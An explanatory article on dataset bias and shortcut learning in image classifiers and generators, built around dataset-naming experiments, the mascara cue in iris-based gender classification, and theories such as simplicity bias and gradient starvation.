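# Dataset bias in image models: how skewed training data causes odd outputs, and how to tell it from misbehaviour

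## What dataset bias is

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the pictures an image model learns from and the cases its designers want it to handle. For example, a collection of animal photographs may show nearly every cow standing on grass. A model trained on it can learn to use grass as a sign of a cow, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. The problem affects both classifiers, which label pictures, and generators, which produce them.

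"Bias" here means more than prejudice. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a collection of indoor furniture images, which is mostly free of social bias but still a very poor sample of the visual world. A skew in the sex, race or country of the people pictured also counts as dataset bias if the model will have to handle a different mix of people.

### How an image model learns

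An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training starts from labelled images. The network processes a small batch of them, and a formula, the loss, turns its errors into a single number. The usual formula is cross-entropy, which for one picture is

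loss = −log(p),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A p of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a p of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training program then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would make the loss smaller, moves every weight a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch.

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, trained a classifier in this way to separate normal from suspicious breast X-rays. They used batches of 80 images, 20 of them suspicious, and made at most 30 passes through the training data. They adjusted only a final layer on top of a network already trained on mammograms. Such training supplies only pixels and labels, with no definition of a tumour, so the classifier can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

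A generator learns to produce whole scenes rather than label them. In the common diffusion type, the training program adds random noise to real pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and subtracts its prediction step by step, often guided by a text prompt. A classifier needs only the features that separate its labels, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that it does not learn what a realistic example looks like. Skewed data therefore tends to give a classifier wrong labels, while in a generator the skew appears in the pictures.

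### Cues and groups

The intended cue is the feature that designers want a model to use. An incidental cue is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what the task is about. Researchers also call this a "shortcut" or a "spurious feature". For example, a system that was meant to predict gender from iris texture (the intended cue) relied partly on mascara (an incidental cue).

Researchers often build such a situation on purpose to study it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes one example, Coloured-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The intended cue is the digit's shape, and the incidental cue is its colour. In the training data, 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high digits are red, and the rest are blue.

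A group is the set of cases that share a label and a cue value. Coloured-MNIST has four: red low digits, blue low digits, red high digits and blue high digits. In the mascara case, women without mascara are a group. Groups matter because a model can do very well on average and still fail completely on one of them.

### What a held-out test can and cannot show

Before training, developers normally set aside a random sample of their pictures and test the finished model on it. This held-out test shows whether the model can handle new pictures from the same collection.

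Suppose a classifier for Coloured-MNIST ignores shape and answers "low" for every red digit and "high" for every blue one. It scores 95% on held-out pictures with the same colour proportions as the training pictures, because only 5% of them are blue low digits or red high digits, all of which it gets wrong. The actual test set colours half of each class red, so colour no longer predicts the class and the same rule scores 50%.

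Real collections seldom come with a balanced test of that kind, and a bigger held-out test is no substitute. If two rules give the same answer on every kind of picture in a collection, no sample from it can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in a set where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It did well on held-out pictures, but its performance fell to the level of random guessing when the researchers moved the objects around, which showed that it had learned location.

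Ordinary benchmarks contain similar signals. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes classifiers trained only on a small, seemingly blank patch of background cut from each image. They scored above chance on every benchmark tested, and the effect was stronger in datasets photographed under controlled conditions than in those gathered from the web. A classifier trained on whole images can use the same signal, and doing so will raise its score on a held-out test.

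An external test uses data collected elsewhere or by other people. It can expose an incidental cue if the new data lacks the cue or pairs it differently with the labels. Some photographic habits are too widespread for an external test to expose. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) observed that photographed objects are almost always in the centre of the frame, and that nearly all the mugs in a web image search had their handles on the right. They also noted that a complete check would mean comparing a dataset with the visual world itself, which could only be represented by another dataset with its own biases.

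### Overfitting, leakage and real differences

Held-out tests were designed to catch overfitting, in which a model memorises its training pictures and learns nothing that carries over to new ones. Liu and He produced a pure case by drawing three random samples from a single collection and training a network to identify which sample each picture came from. With small enough samples, the network scored 100% on the training pictures and about 33% on held-out ones, which is chance. A model that relies on an incidental cue scores well on held-out pictures too, because the cue is present throughout the collection.

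Leakage happens when information about the test cases gets into training. A mammography exam has four views. If two views of one patient go into training and two into the test, a model can score higher by matching the patient. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues prevented this by dividing their data by patient, so that nobody appeared in more than one part. This person-disjoint split removes the leak but not dataset bias. If one clinic's scanner leaves a mark on the images of all the suspicious cases, that mark will also appear on the images of new patients with suspicious cases.

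A real difference between groups in the world is harder to distinguish from dataset bias, because the pictures can look identical. Cows stand on grass more often than on sand. A collection that shows them on grass as often as hikers see them there is a fair sample for a model that sorts hikers' photographs, even though grass is still an incidental cue. The same collection is biased for a model that has to spot cows straying onto a beach. Torralba and Efros write that it makes little sense to speak of a bias-free representation without specifying the observer and the task.

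### Experiments that name the dataset

If the large image collections were all fair samples of the same visual world, nobody should be able to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this by taking 1,000 pictures from each of twelve collections popular at the time and training a simple classifier to identify the source. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Part of that reflects the collections' different aims, since some focus on city streets and others on single objects. But when they repeated the test with cropped images of cars from five collections, the classifier still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had more than its share of side views, and another had more than its share of racing cars.

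To measure how much worse classifiers do on pictures from other collections, they then trained classifiers on each of six collections to find pictures containing a car, and tested each classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above those without; 100 is perfect, and random ranking would give about 5 here. On the test from ImageNet, a very large web collection, a classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 and one trained on PASCAL, a smaller benchmark, scored 43.9. Comparing scores on the same test is fairer because some tests are harder than others. The ImageNet classifier scored only 36.0 on PASCAL's test, but a classifier trained on PASCAL scored just 35.2 there. Averaged over all six collections, the score was 53.4 when training and test data came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. Each test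 set counts equally in both averages, so the difficulty of the tests cannot explain the gap.

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes:

- selection, or which pictures get into the collection;
- capture, or how photographers frame their subjects;
- labelling, since one person's "grass" is another's "lawn";
- the negative examples, meaning the pictures that stand for everything else.

Bias in the negative examples, the images that don't contain the object, gets less attention than it should. If a collection has many pictures of boats on water and few of empty water, a classifier can do well in training by detecting water, without learning to recognize boats.

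The collections of the following decade were far larger and supposedly more varied. Liu and He tried the naming game on three of them: YFCC, with 100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr; CC, with 12 million pictures and captions from the web; and DataComp, with a billion pictures from a general crawl of the web. They trained a modern network on a million pictures from each. It correctly named the source of 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

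To find out what the networks were using, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, reduced the pictures to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version. Their training runs were shorter, so the score to compare against is 82.0%.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
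| Map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object types, pixel by pixel | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by another model | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that the collections differ mainly in their subjects and in how those subjects are shaped and arranged. YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes and people, DataComp towards single objects and graphics on plain backgrounds, and CC mixes the two. The skew also passes into image generators. When the researchers trained a separate generator on each collection, a classifier correctly identified which collection lay behind a generated picture 77.6% of the time.

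Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that reading. The three collections hold pictures of different sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. To isolate these traces, the researchers shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained only on what remained scored 88–89%, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves. When the researchers passed every picture through a smaller intermediate size before training, accuracy dropped from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also grouped the pictures by content without giving the algorithm the dataset names, and the groups matched the sources only 47% of the time.

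Resizing traces probably do account for a good part of the 84.7%. They can hardly explain the caption results, since captions contain no pixels. The leftovers also hold some content, because subtraction preserves fine edges and therefore parts of the outlines. The 47% may understate how much the content differs, because a grouping algorithm picks out the largest divisions in the data, such as animals from vehicles, and these need not match the sources. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves find people and indoor scenes in CC, product shots in DataComp and landscapes in YFCC. Both sides accept that the content differs, but they disagree about how much.

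### Why a recognisable dataset need not be a harmful one

A network trained to identify which collection an image came from can use any difference between the collections, however trivial. Such differences help a network trained to recognise cows only if they help predict the label "cow". If every collection had the same share of cows, knowing an image's collection would not help predict the label.

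Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, using 47 networks that turn pictures into numerical summaries for other programs to use. The summaries carried traces of the camera and of processing such as file compression, often too subtle for a person to see. These traces helped recognition when pictures with the same label shared the same processing, and hurt it when pictures with different labels did. Liu and He found that training on a mix of six recognisable collections, with the total number of pictures unchanged, gave a better average result across all six than training on any single one.

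The mammography study has the opposite arrangement. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues started with X-rays from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador and added abnormal cases from two outside collections. All the normal images still came from the screening programme, so any sign of an outside source during training always meant "abnormal". A classifier could tell the three sources apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. On a fixed test set from the screening programme, adding both sets of outside cases to the training data cut the AUC for suspicious findings from 0.737 to 0.620, and the share of suspicious images that the model caught fell from 66% to 53%.

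The researchers infer that the model had drifted towards detecting the source of an image. That is plausible, but they did not rule out other causes. The outside cases also tended to show more obvious lesions than those seen in a screening programme, and this difference alone could have worsened the model's performance. Adding normal images from the same outside sources would test the inference directly, but neither collection has any.

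## The mascara case: a gender classifier that read make-up

Iris recognition systems identify people by the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. From 2007, several research groups tried to predict gender from the same texture. This could roughly halve the time needed to search a database, because the system would only have to look through the men or the women. Some groups reported accuracies of around 90%, although none had described what distinguishes a man's iris from a woman's. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer, 2017) presented evidence that part of this success came from eye make-up.

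### The earlier claims

The highest accuracy in Kuehlkamp and colleagues' survey of earlier work is 96.67%, for a method from 2014. That figure is the method's accuracy on men alone (145 of 150). *Gender Classification from Iris Images using Fusion of Uniform Local Binary Patterns*, by Tapia, Perez and Bowyer, reports 86% accuracy on women (129 of 150) and an overall accuracy of 91.33% for left eyes.

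The method compares each pixel of the iris with its eight neighbours and records which neighbours are darker. The result is called a local binary pattern (LBP). The method counts how often each pattern occurs in small windows across the iris, and a classifier learns to tell men and women apart by these counts.

The team believed that no one appeared in both the training and test sets. Two years later, the same three researchers, Tapia, Perez and Bowyer, corrected this in *Gender Classification from the Same Iris Code Used for Recognition*. They explained that an error in selecting images had left the collection with fewer than 500 people instead of 1,500, and an average of about six images per person. Many people in the test set therefore also appeared in the training set. This leakage is especially serious with irises, because they are distinctive enough to identify people.

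The results in the 2016 paper show how much the mistake may have inflated accuracy. Recognition systems turn iris texture into a string of bits called the iris code. A classifier using the whole code for the left eye scored 87.33% on the faulty collection and 77.33% on a new one with 1,500 different people. The researchers raised the score on the new collection to 85.33% by selecting the most informative bits, and to 89% by combining both eyes.

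Leakage cannot account for every high figure, though, because some classifiers also did well on people who were not in their training data. Two other papers in the 2017 survey did not keep the people in their training and test sets separate, and they reported 75% and 83%. Lagree and Bowyer (2011) did keep them separate and reported between 47% and 62%. But Fairhurst and colleagues (2015) reached 81% with a person-disjoint split, and the 85% and 89% from 2016 also came from one.

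### The photographs and the make-up

Kuehlkamp and colleagues used the corrected collection, Gender From Iris (GFI). It contains 3,000 near-infrared photographs, one of each eye for 750 men and 750 women. Iris scanners use near-infrared light because it shows the texture of dark irises as well as light ones.

Before classification, a program finds the inner and outer edges of the iris, cuts out the ring and unwraps it into a rectangle. It also tries to detect eyelids and eyelashes that cover part of the iris, and records the covered pixels in an occlusion mask. The researchers trained some networks on the unwrapped iris with the mask applied, and others on the whole photograph, which also shows the lids, lashes and surrounding skin.

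They then labelled every photograph in the collection that showed mascara or eyeliner. Just over 60% of the women's images showed make-up, and none of the men's did, which gives three groups: men, women with make-up and women without. Whenever a classifier detects make-up in this collection, "woman" is therefore the correct answer.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The first experiment measured the effect of letting the same people appear in both the training and test images. The researchers trained a simple neural network separately on the older collection, which has several images per eye, and on GFI, which has only one. They randomly split each collection into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over ten splits. Accuracy was 77% on the older collection and 61% on GFI.

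The collections contain different people, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the split. Dividing the older collection both ways would have done so. Still, the older collection had fewer people to learn from, which should have made it harder to find a general difference between men and women. The 2016 comparison, which had the same weakness, also found a large gap in the same direction.

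Kuehlkamp and colleagues also warn against trusting a single random split, which most earlier papers had done. They report single-split accuracies from 40% to 100%. That range does not fit the spread of about 3 points they quote for their ten-trial averages, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs. The advice to average over many splits holds either way.

#### Brightness

Mascara makes eyelashes thicker and darker, so the researchers checked whether it also made the photographs darker on average. It did, both across the whole photograph and within the iris region. A single brightness cut-off correctly separated men from women with make-up more than 60% of the time. The same kind of rule scored about 50% on men and women without make-up, no better than guessing. So only the photographs of women wearing make-up were darker.

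This result shows that the cue is present in the pictures, but a trained network might still ignore it. Two other results suggest that the networks relied on something similarly crude. Networks given the raw pixels of the iris region averaged about 60%, roughly the same as the brightness cut-off. On whole photographs, a simple network given images of 60 by 69 pixels did as well as a more complex one given images of up to 285 by 360. Much of an iris's fine texture disappears at the smaller size, so the networks were probably using larger features.

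LBP gave the best result on the iris region, 66%. Overall brightness cannot explain this score directly, because LBP records only whether a pixel is lighter or darker than its neighbours. Eyelashes left in the iris region could explain it, since a lash is a dark line with sharp edges, but so could real differences in iris texture. The researchers did not report the LBP scores separately for women with and without make-up, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

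They also tried Gabor filters, which iris recognition systems use to pick out texture of a particular fineness. Accuracy fell to about 57%, possibly because the filters suppressed the traces of mascara. However, the researchers had chosen settings close to those that recognition systems use to tell individuals apart, and they acknowledge that such settings may also suppress iris features shared by people of the same gender.

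#### Changing who is in the training set

When the researchers trained the network on all three groups, it classified about 80% of whole photographs correctly. It did best on women with make-up and worst on women without it, as one would expect if it treated make-up as a sign of a woman and its absence as a sign of a man.

They then trained a network on equal numbers of men and women without make-up, using a random sample of the men. Its accuracy on women without make-up improved, but on whole photographs its accuracy on men dropped by almost as much, and the overall score fell. Another network, trained on men and women with make-up, scored 88% on whole photographs and 64% on the iris region.

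The 88% is hard to interpret because the paper does not state whether the test images for this network still included women without make-up. If they did not, the test was easier, because it left out the group that the network found hardest. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), in *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, later ran a similar comparison with every group in the test. On the GFI photographs, a classifier using features from a larger network scored 80.5% after training on all groups and 79.5% after training on men and women with make-up. The lack of improvement suggests that an easier test contributed a lot to the 88%.

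### Two ways for mascara to reach the iris region

Mascara goes on the lashes, so a network that receives only the iris should have no access to it. To test whether the image preparation was letting gender information through, Kuehlkamp and colleagues trained a network on the occlusion masks alone. These black-and-white masks show which pixels the program marked as hidden and contain no iris texture. The network still scored about 60%, close to what other networks achieved with the iris images. This is a cue-only test because the network received the suspected cue without the intended one.

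The researchers describe two routes by which mascara can affect the prepared image:

- If the program fails to detect some lashes, they stay in the picture as if they were part of the iris. Mascara makes these leftovers darker.
- If the program does detect the lashes, it masks them. Mascara makes lashes easier to detect, so the masked area becomes larger.

A better lash detector would therefore not remove the cue. It would leave fewer dark streaks in the iris region but enlarge the masked area, and a network can learn from the shape of that area too.

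The mask-only test shows that a score of 60% on prepared iris images is not evidence that iris texture contains information about gender, because a network can reach that score without any texture. The test does not prove that mascara produced the whole signal in the masks. Eyelid shape, natural lash length and how wide people open their eyes also affect how much of the iris is hidden, and any of these may differ on average between men and women.

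### A larger collection

For their follow-up, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer collected 6,240 images of 2,005 people, all taken with the same model of scanner. They selected the images by hand for good focus, alignment and lighting, and little obstruction of the iris. About 60% of the women's images again showed make-up, and none of the men's did. The researchers split the data at random 30 times, so that no person appeared in more than one part of a split. Every test part contained men, women with make-up and women without.

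The researchers compared several methods. One was VGGNet, an image network already trained on everyday photographs. They trained only its later layers to predict gender. A much simpler method, a linear classifier, used just 18 measurements, such as the position and size of the iris and pupil, the sharpness of the image, the share of the iris that was hidden and the average brightness of five bands of the iris. The table shows average accuracies for these two methods, with VGGNet tested on both whole photographs and the iris region.

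| Training images | Whole photograph, VGGNet | Iris region, VGGNet | Iris region, 18 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 80.8% | 63.4% | 61.2% |
| Men and women without make-up | 69.0% | 56.3% | 58.1% |
| Men and women with make-up | 77.5% | 61.6% | 59.9% |

Leaving women with make-up out of training lowered VGGNet's score on whole photographs by almost 12 points, while leaving out women without make-up lowered it by only about 3. The same pattern appears in the iris region, which should contain no make-up.

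In the last column, eighteen coarse measurements came within about 2 points of VGGNet, even though they cannot describe the fine texture of an iris. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer take this as a reason to doubt that the network had found anything more complex in the iris region. The similar scores are only indirect evidence, since two methods can reach them by different means.

### Other explanations for the drop

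Removing a group from training takes away a cue, but it also shrinks the training set, and a smaller set tends to lower accuracy whichever pictures are missing.

Comparing the two reduced training sets partly answers this. The researchers say they balanced the number of people from each group, so the two sets should have been similar in size. Yet on whole photographs, the network trained without make-up scored 69.0% and the one trained with it scored 77.5%. The scores without make-up varied more from split to split, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, but the other methods in the study also scored higher with make-up.

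The collection also allowed a more direct test, because it included photographs of 143 of the women both with and without make-up. The researchers combined these pairs with two photographs of each man to make a much smaller training set. If make-up was what mattered, a network trained on this set should have done better than one trained only on photographs without make-up, despite having less data.

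With the 18 measurements, average accuracy stayed low but the scores covered a wider range, which the researchers took as a sign that make-up helped even in a small training set. With VGGNet, the paired set did about as badly as the set without make-up, so the amount of training data probably explains part of the drop.

The test sets included women wearing make-up, even for networks trained on images without it. Those networks' scores may have fallen partly because mascara made the test images unfamiliar, and not just because the networks had lost a useful cue. Training on women with make-up and testing partly on women without it lowered the score much less, but the two mismatches may not be equally hard. Testing only on men and women without make-up would have avoided the problem. Together with the group scores from 2017, the results are good evidence that the networks used make-up, but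 they do not show precisely how much it contributed.

The area around the eye also contained cues other than make-up. The network that had never been trained on make-up still scored 69.0% on whole photographs, well above chance. Viedma, Tapia and colleagues (2019), in *Relevant features for gender classification in NIR periocular images*, also concluded that the most relevant information lies around the eye and not in the iris. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer report that Manyala and colleagues (2018) classified gender with 80% to 95% accuracy from eyebrows alone. An eyebrow may be an acceptable cue for a system meant to predict gender from any part of the picture, but it is an incidental cue when researchers claim to be measuring iris texture.

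### Looking for gender in the iris itself

To test how much the iris itself revealed about gender, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer calculated how often lids or lashes hid each pixel across the collection. They then blacked out the pixels most often hidden and trained new networks on the rest. Every image got the same mask, so the shape of the mask could no longer reveal anything about the person.

Chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy on the unwrapped iris was 64.2% without this kind of masking. It fell to 56.8% at an intermediate setting, and to 53.4% when the researchers kept only pixels with more than a 99% probability of being clear.

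Blacking out pixels removes information of every kind, including any real gender differences in the iris, so the researchers compared two regions of similar area. One was the part of the iris that was usually clear, and the other lay outside it, where lids and lashes are common. Networks trained on the outside region scored higher, although their results varied more.

The control shows that area alone does not determine the score, and that the surroundings of the iris contain more gender information than the iris does. It does not show that the iris contains none, because a network might need to see most of the iris to detect faint gender differences spread across it. Blacking out random parts of the iris, with the same total area, would have shown how much accuracy falls from losing texture alone.

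The 2016 paper contains some evidence for a stronger signal. Tapia and colleagues tested their classifier on 324 people not in GFI, and it scored 76.66% for left eyes and 78.33% for right eyes. When they corrected the outlines of the irises and masks by hand, the scores rose to 84.66% and 85.33%. If the classifier had mainly been using undetected lashes, cleaning up the images should have lowered the scores.

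The researchers' hand corrections dealt with dark lashes left in the picture, but the classifier may still have used the shape of the masks. The bits their method found most informative were somewhat concentrated where lids and lashes can cover the iris.

Perez and Tapia, two of the researchers behind the early high scores, later took up this problem. In *Impact of Occlusion Masks on Gender Classification from Iris Texture*, Yáñez, Tapia and colleagues (2024) devised masks that carry no gender information. They paired each iris image with one from the other gender that had a similar mask, then applied a merged mask to both, hiding every pixel that either original mask hid. Each merged mask therefore occurred once with a man and once with a woman. Because the original masks were similar, merging them hid little more of the iris. The team also corrected errors in the outlines by hand to measure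 their effect.

They found that the masks accounted for 6.92% of classification accuracy on average. If this means percentage points, that is substantial. Kuehlkamp and colleagues reached 66% with LBP, only 16 points above chance, so a loss of 7 points would remove over two-fifths of that margin. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies.

The paired masks are a fairer test than blacking out everything that lids and lashes might cover, because they keep more of the iris. The iris texture may still carry a real but modest gender signal, though nobody has shown what that signal looks like. Even with paired masks, any lashes left in the picture could contribute to the score.

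Some papers still claim very high scores. *Authentication through gender classification from iris images using support vector machine* (2021) reports 98% on another collection. To interpret that figure, a reader would need to know whether anyone appears in both the training and test sets, how many of the women wore make-up, and what the classifier scores on the masks alone.

### When mascara only hides the iris

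Mascara also causes errors in ordinary iris recognition, for a different reason. A recognition system compares two iris codes and declares a match if the fraction of bits that differ is below a set threshold. Doyle, Flynn and Bowyer (2013), in *Effects of mascara on iris recognition*, studied how mascara interferes with this comparison. Dark lashes cover some of the iris texture and change the bits that the system computes there. The codes from two photographs of the same eye then differ more than they should, and the system may fail to recognise someone who is in its database, an error called a false non-match.

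That failure comes from occlusion, not from a learned association with mascara. The system would make the same kind of error if lashes without make-up, or a drooping eyelid, covered the same part of the iris. Detecting the lashes more accurately is a sensible remedy, because the system can then leave the hidden parts of the iris out of the comparison. In the gender classifier, the same improvement can turn a dark streak into a larger mask without removing the learned association between make-up and gender.

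The same system can both use mascara as a cue and make errors when lashes cover the iris. Tapia and colleagues reported that mascara made women harder to classify correctly, the opposite of what the 2017 study found. When straight lashes covered part of the iris, their classifier got 67 of 117 left eyes and 78 of 117 right eyes wrong. They attributed the errors to lashes that their program had failed to mask, and the improvement after they corrected the images by hand supports that explanation. The direction of the error therefore helps distinguish the two problems. A classifier that has learned to use mascara tends to do better on women who wear it and worse on women who do not, while one that fails because lashes hide the iris does worse on women who wear mascara.

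## Why training favours an incidental cue

The gender classifiers in the mascara case did worst on women without make-up. A calculation with round numbers shows that even the best possible classifier can make the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't necessarily mean the training was faulty.

### A rule that scores 80%

Suppose that half the people in a collection are women, and that 60% of the women and none of the men wear mascara. A rule that labels everyone with mascara a woman and everyone else a man would be right about all 50 men and 30 of the 50 women in a group of 100, which is 80% accuracy. In a place where half the people are women but nobody wears mascara, the same rule would label everyone a man, and its accuracy would be 50%.

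Suppose that the intended cue, iris texture, points to the correct gender 60% of the time, equally often for men and women, and regardless of mascara. It cannot improve the answers for people with mascara, because they are all women. The other 70 people are 50 men and 20 women, so the odds for each of them are 2.5 to 1 in favour of "man".

The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio. An iris that suggests "woman" occurs in 60% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 1.5. Without mascara, the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of "man". An iris that suggests "woman" lowers them to about 1.7 to 1 (2.5 ÷ 1.5), and one that suggests "man" raises them to 3.75 to 1 (2.5 × 1.5). "Man" is the best guess in both cases, so the most accurate classifier that can use both cues labels every woman without mascara a man.

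To change any decision, the iris cue would need a likelihood ratio above 2.5. If it is right with probability p, that means p/(1 − p) > 2.5, or p above about 71%. The bar depends on how many women wear mascara. For a share m it is 1/(2 − m):

| Women who wear mascara | Accuracy of the mascara rule | Accuracy the iris cue needs to change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 65% | 59% |
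| 60% | 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% | 91% |

A model can therefore do best on the given data by ignoring the intended cue. Developers who choose between the two cues by held-out accuracy will pick mascara, which scores 80% against 60% for the iris, even though the iris would be more accurate where nobody wears mascara. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly proves that, in models that predict a number, relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on new data from the same source.

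Training minimises the loss rather than the number of errors, and the loss falls when the predicted probability improves, even if the decision stays the same. With no cue, the average cross-entropy loss in this example is 0.693. Using mascara lowers it to 0.419, and adding the iris lowers it only to 0.407. A perfectly trained network would still make some use of the iris, but the gain is less than a twentieth of the gain from mascara.

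### Shortcut learning

The calculation applies when the intended cue is weak. But networks also rely on incidental cues when the intended one would have been enough. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons learned to classify them by location, although shape would have worked just as well. Much of the research on why this happens dates from 2018 to 2020.

When a model learns an incidental cue instead of the intended rule, Geirhos and colleagues call it shortcut learning. The loss depends only on the training pictures, so a shortcut that fits them as well as the intended rule has the same loss.

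Which cue a network learns depends partly on its design. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, with separate weights for every position in the picture, which made location easy to learn. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have ruled out the location shortcut. Other shortcuts are still possible. Standard image classifiers rely heavily on surface texture, and one labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

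### Simplicity bias

Many networks also favour simple cues over complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the cue allows. A brightness cut-off needs one piece, while a cue for which low and high values both mean "man" and middle values mean "woman" needs two.

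The researchers tested networks on pictures made by stacking two images. A handwritten 0 always appeared with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. A network trained only on the photographs scored 95.4%, so they were nearly enough to separate the classes. Four standard networks trained on the stacked pictures scored 100%, but when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling the photographs made no difference, so the networks had learned nothing from them that affected their answers.

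In that experiment the digit was the more reliable cue, so ignoring the photograph did not reduce accuracy on held-out pictures. Shah and colleagues also created artificial data in which the simple cue was the less reliable one. Each example had 50 measurements. A single threshold on one of them separated the classes with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 could separate the classes perfectly, but only with six thresholds, because the classes alternated across seven bands of values.

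Small networks scored about 95% on held-out examples, but their score fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple measurement. When the researchers removed that measurement before training, the same kinds of network reached 100%. The mascara calculation cannot explain this result, because the most accurate classifier would have used the complex measurements.

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified version of the data. After training, its weights on the complex cue had barely moved from their random starting values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data, where features are easier to define. They give a more general definition and proof of the bias for such networks.

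The cues in real photographs are not ranked by simplicity, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the incidental ones tend to be simple. The mascara case fits the hypothesis, since dark lashes are much easier to detect than a faint pattern spread across the iris. The preference for simple cues may also matter when there is no incidental cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that this preference can widen the accuracy gap between groups even in balanced data, if one group is harder for the model to learn.

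### Gradient starvation

An easy cue can also make a network learn a harder one more slowly or not at all. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a theory of it for cross-entropy loss.

The training program uses the gradient to adjust each weight. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, a picture's influence on the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 for a picture at p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one at p = 0.99.

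Suppose a network quickly learns to use mascara and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for most women who wear it. Their irises may also contain useful information, but these pictures now hardly change the weights, so the network has to learn about irises mainly from people without mascara.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide, idealised networks. Call the strength of the stronger feature s₁ and the trained network's response to the weaker feature z₂. If learning one feature affects learning the other, then

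dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0.

In other words, making the strong feature stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the weak one.

They illustrated this with two classes of points on a plane. At first no straight line could separate the classes, and a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate was just enough to separate them. The network now used only that coordinate, even after longer training.

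They also used a version of Coloured-MNIST in which colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier using only shape could score at most 75%. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training pictures and 23.7% on the test. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test.

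The odds in the training data are enough to explain that result, without gradient starvation. Colour gives odds of at least 4 to 1 in training, and shape gives at most 3 to 1. When the two disagree, the label that colour favours is always more likely, so the most accurate classifier for the training data predicts from colour alone, as in the mascara calculation.

The researchers' experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is better evidence that networks neglect a sufficient cue. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures, or 0.85%, showed blond men. An ordinary network scored 94.61% overall but 40.35% on blond men, its worst group.

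Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on the network's outputs, designed to stop strong features from keeping the network from learning weak ones. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.24%, while the average fell to 91.64%. The pictures of blond men therefore contained enough information to classify most of them. This fits the theory but does not isolate the mechanism, because they tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, which could itself have made the network more likely to classify pictures as "blond".

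### Larger models and small groups

A larger network can do worse on small groups, even though it has room for more cues. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes on the same hair-colour task. The smallest network got 25.6% of the pictures wrong in the group it did worst on. Networks large enough to fit every training picture got more than 60% wrong in their worst group, even though their average error was lower.

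The same thing happened with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The best small model misclassified 26.6% of the pictures in its worst group, while the large ones misclassified at least 42.4% of theirs.

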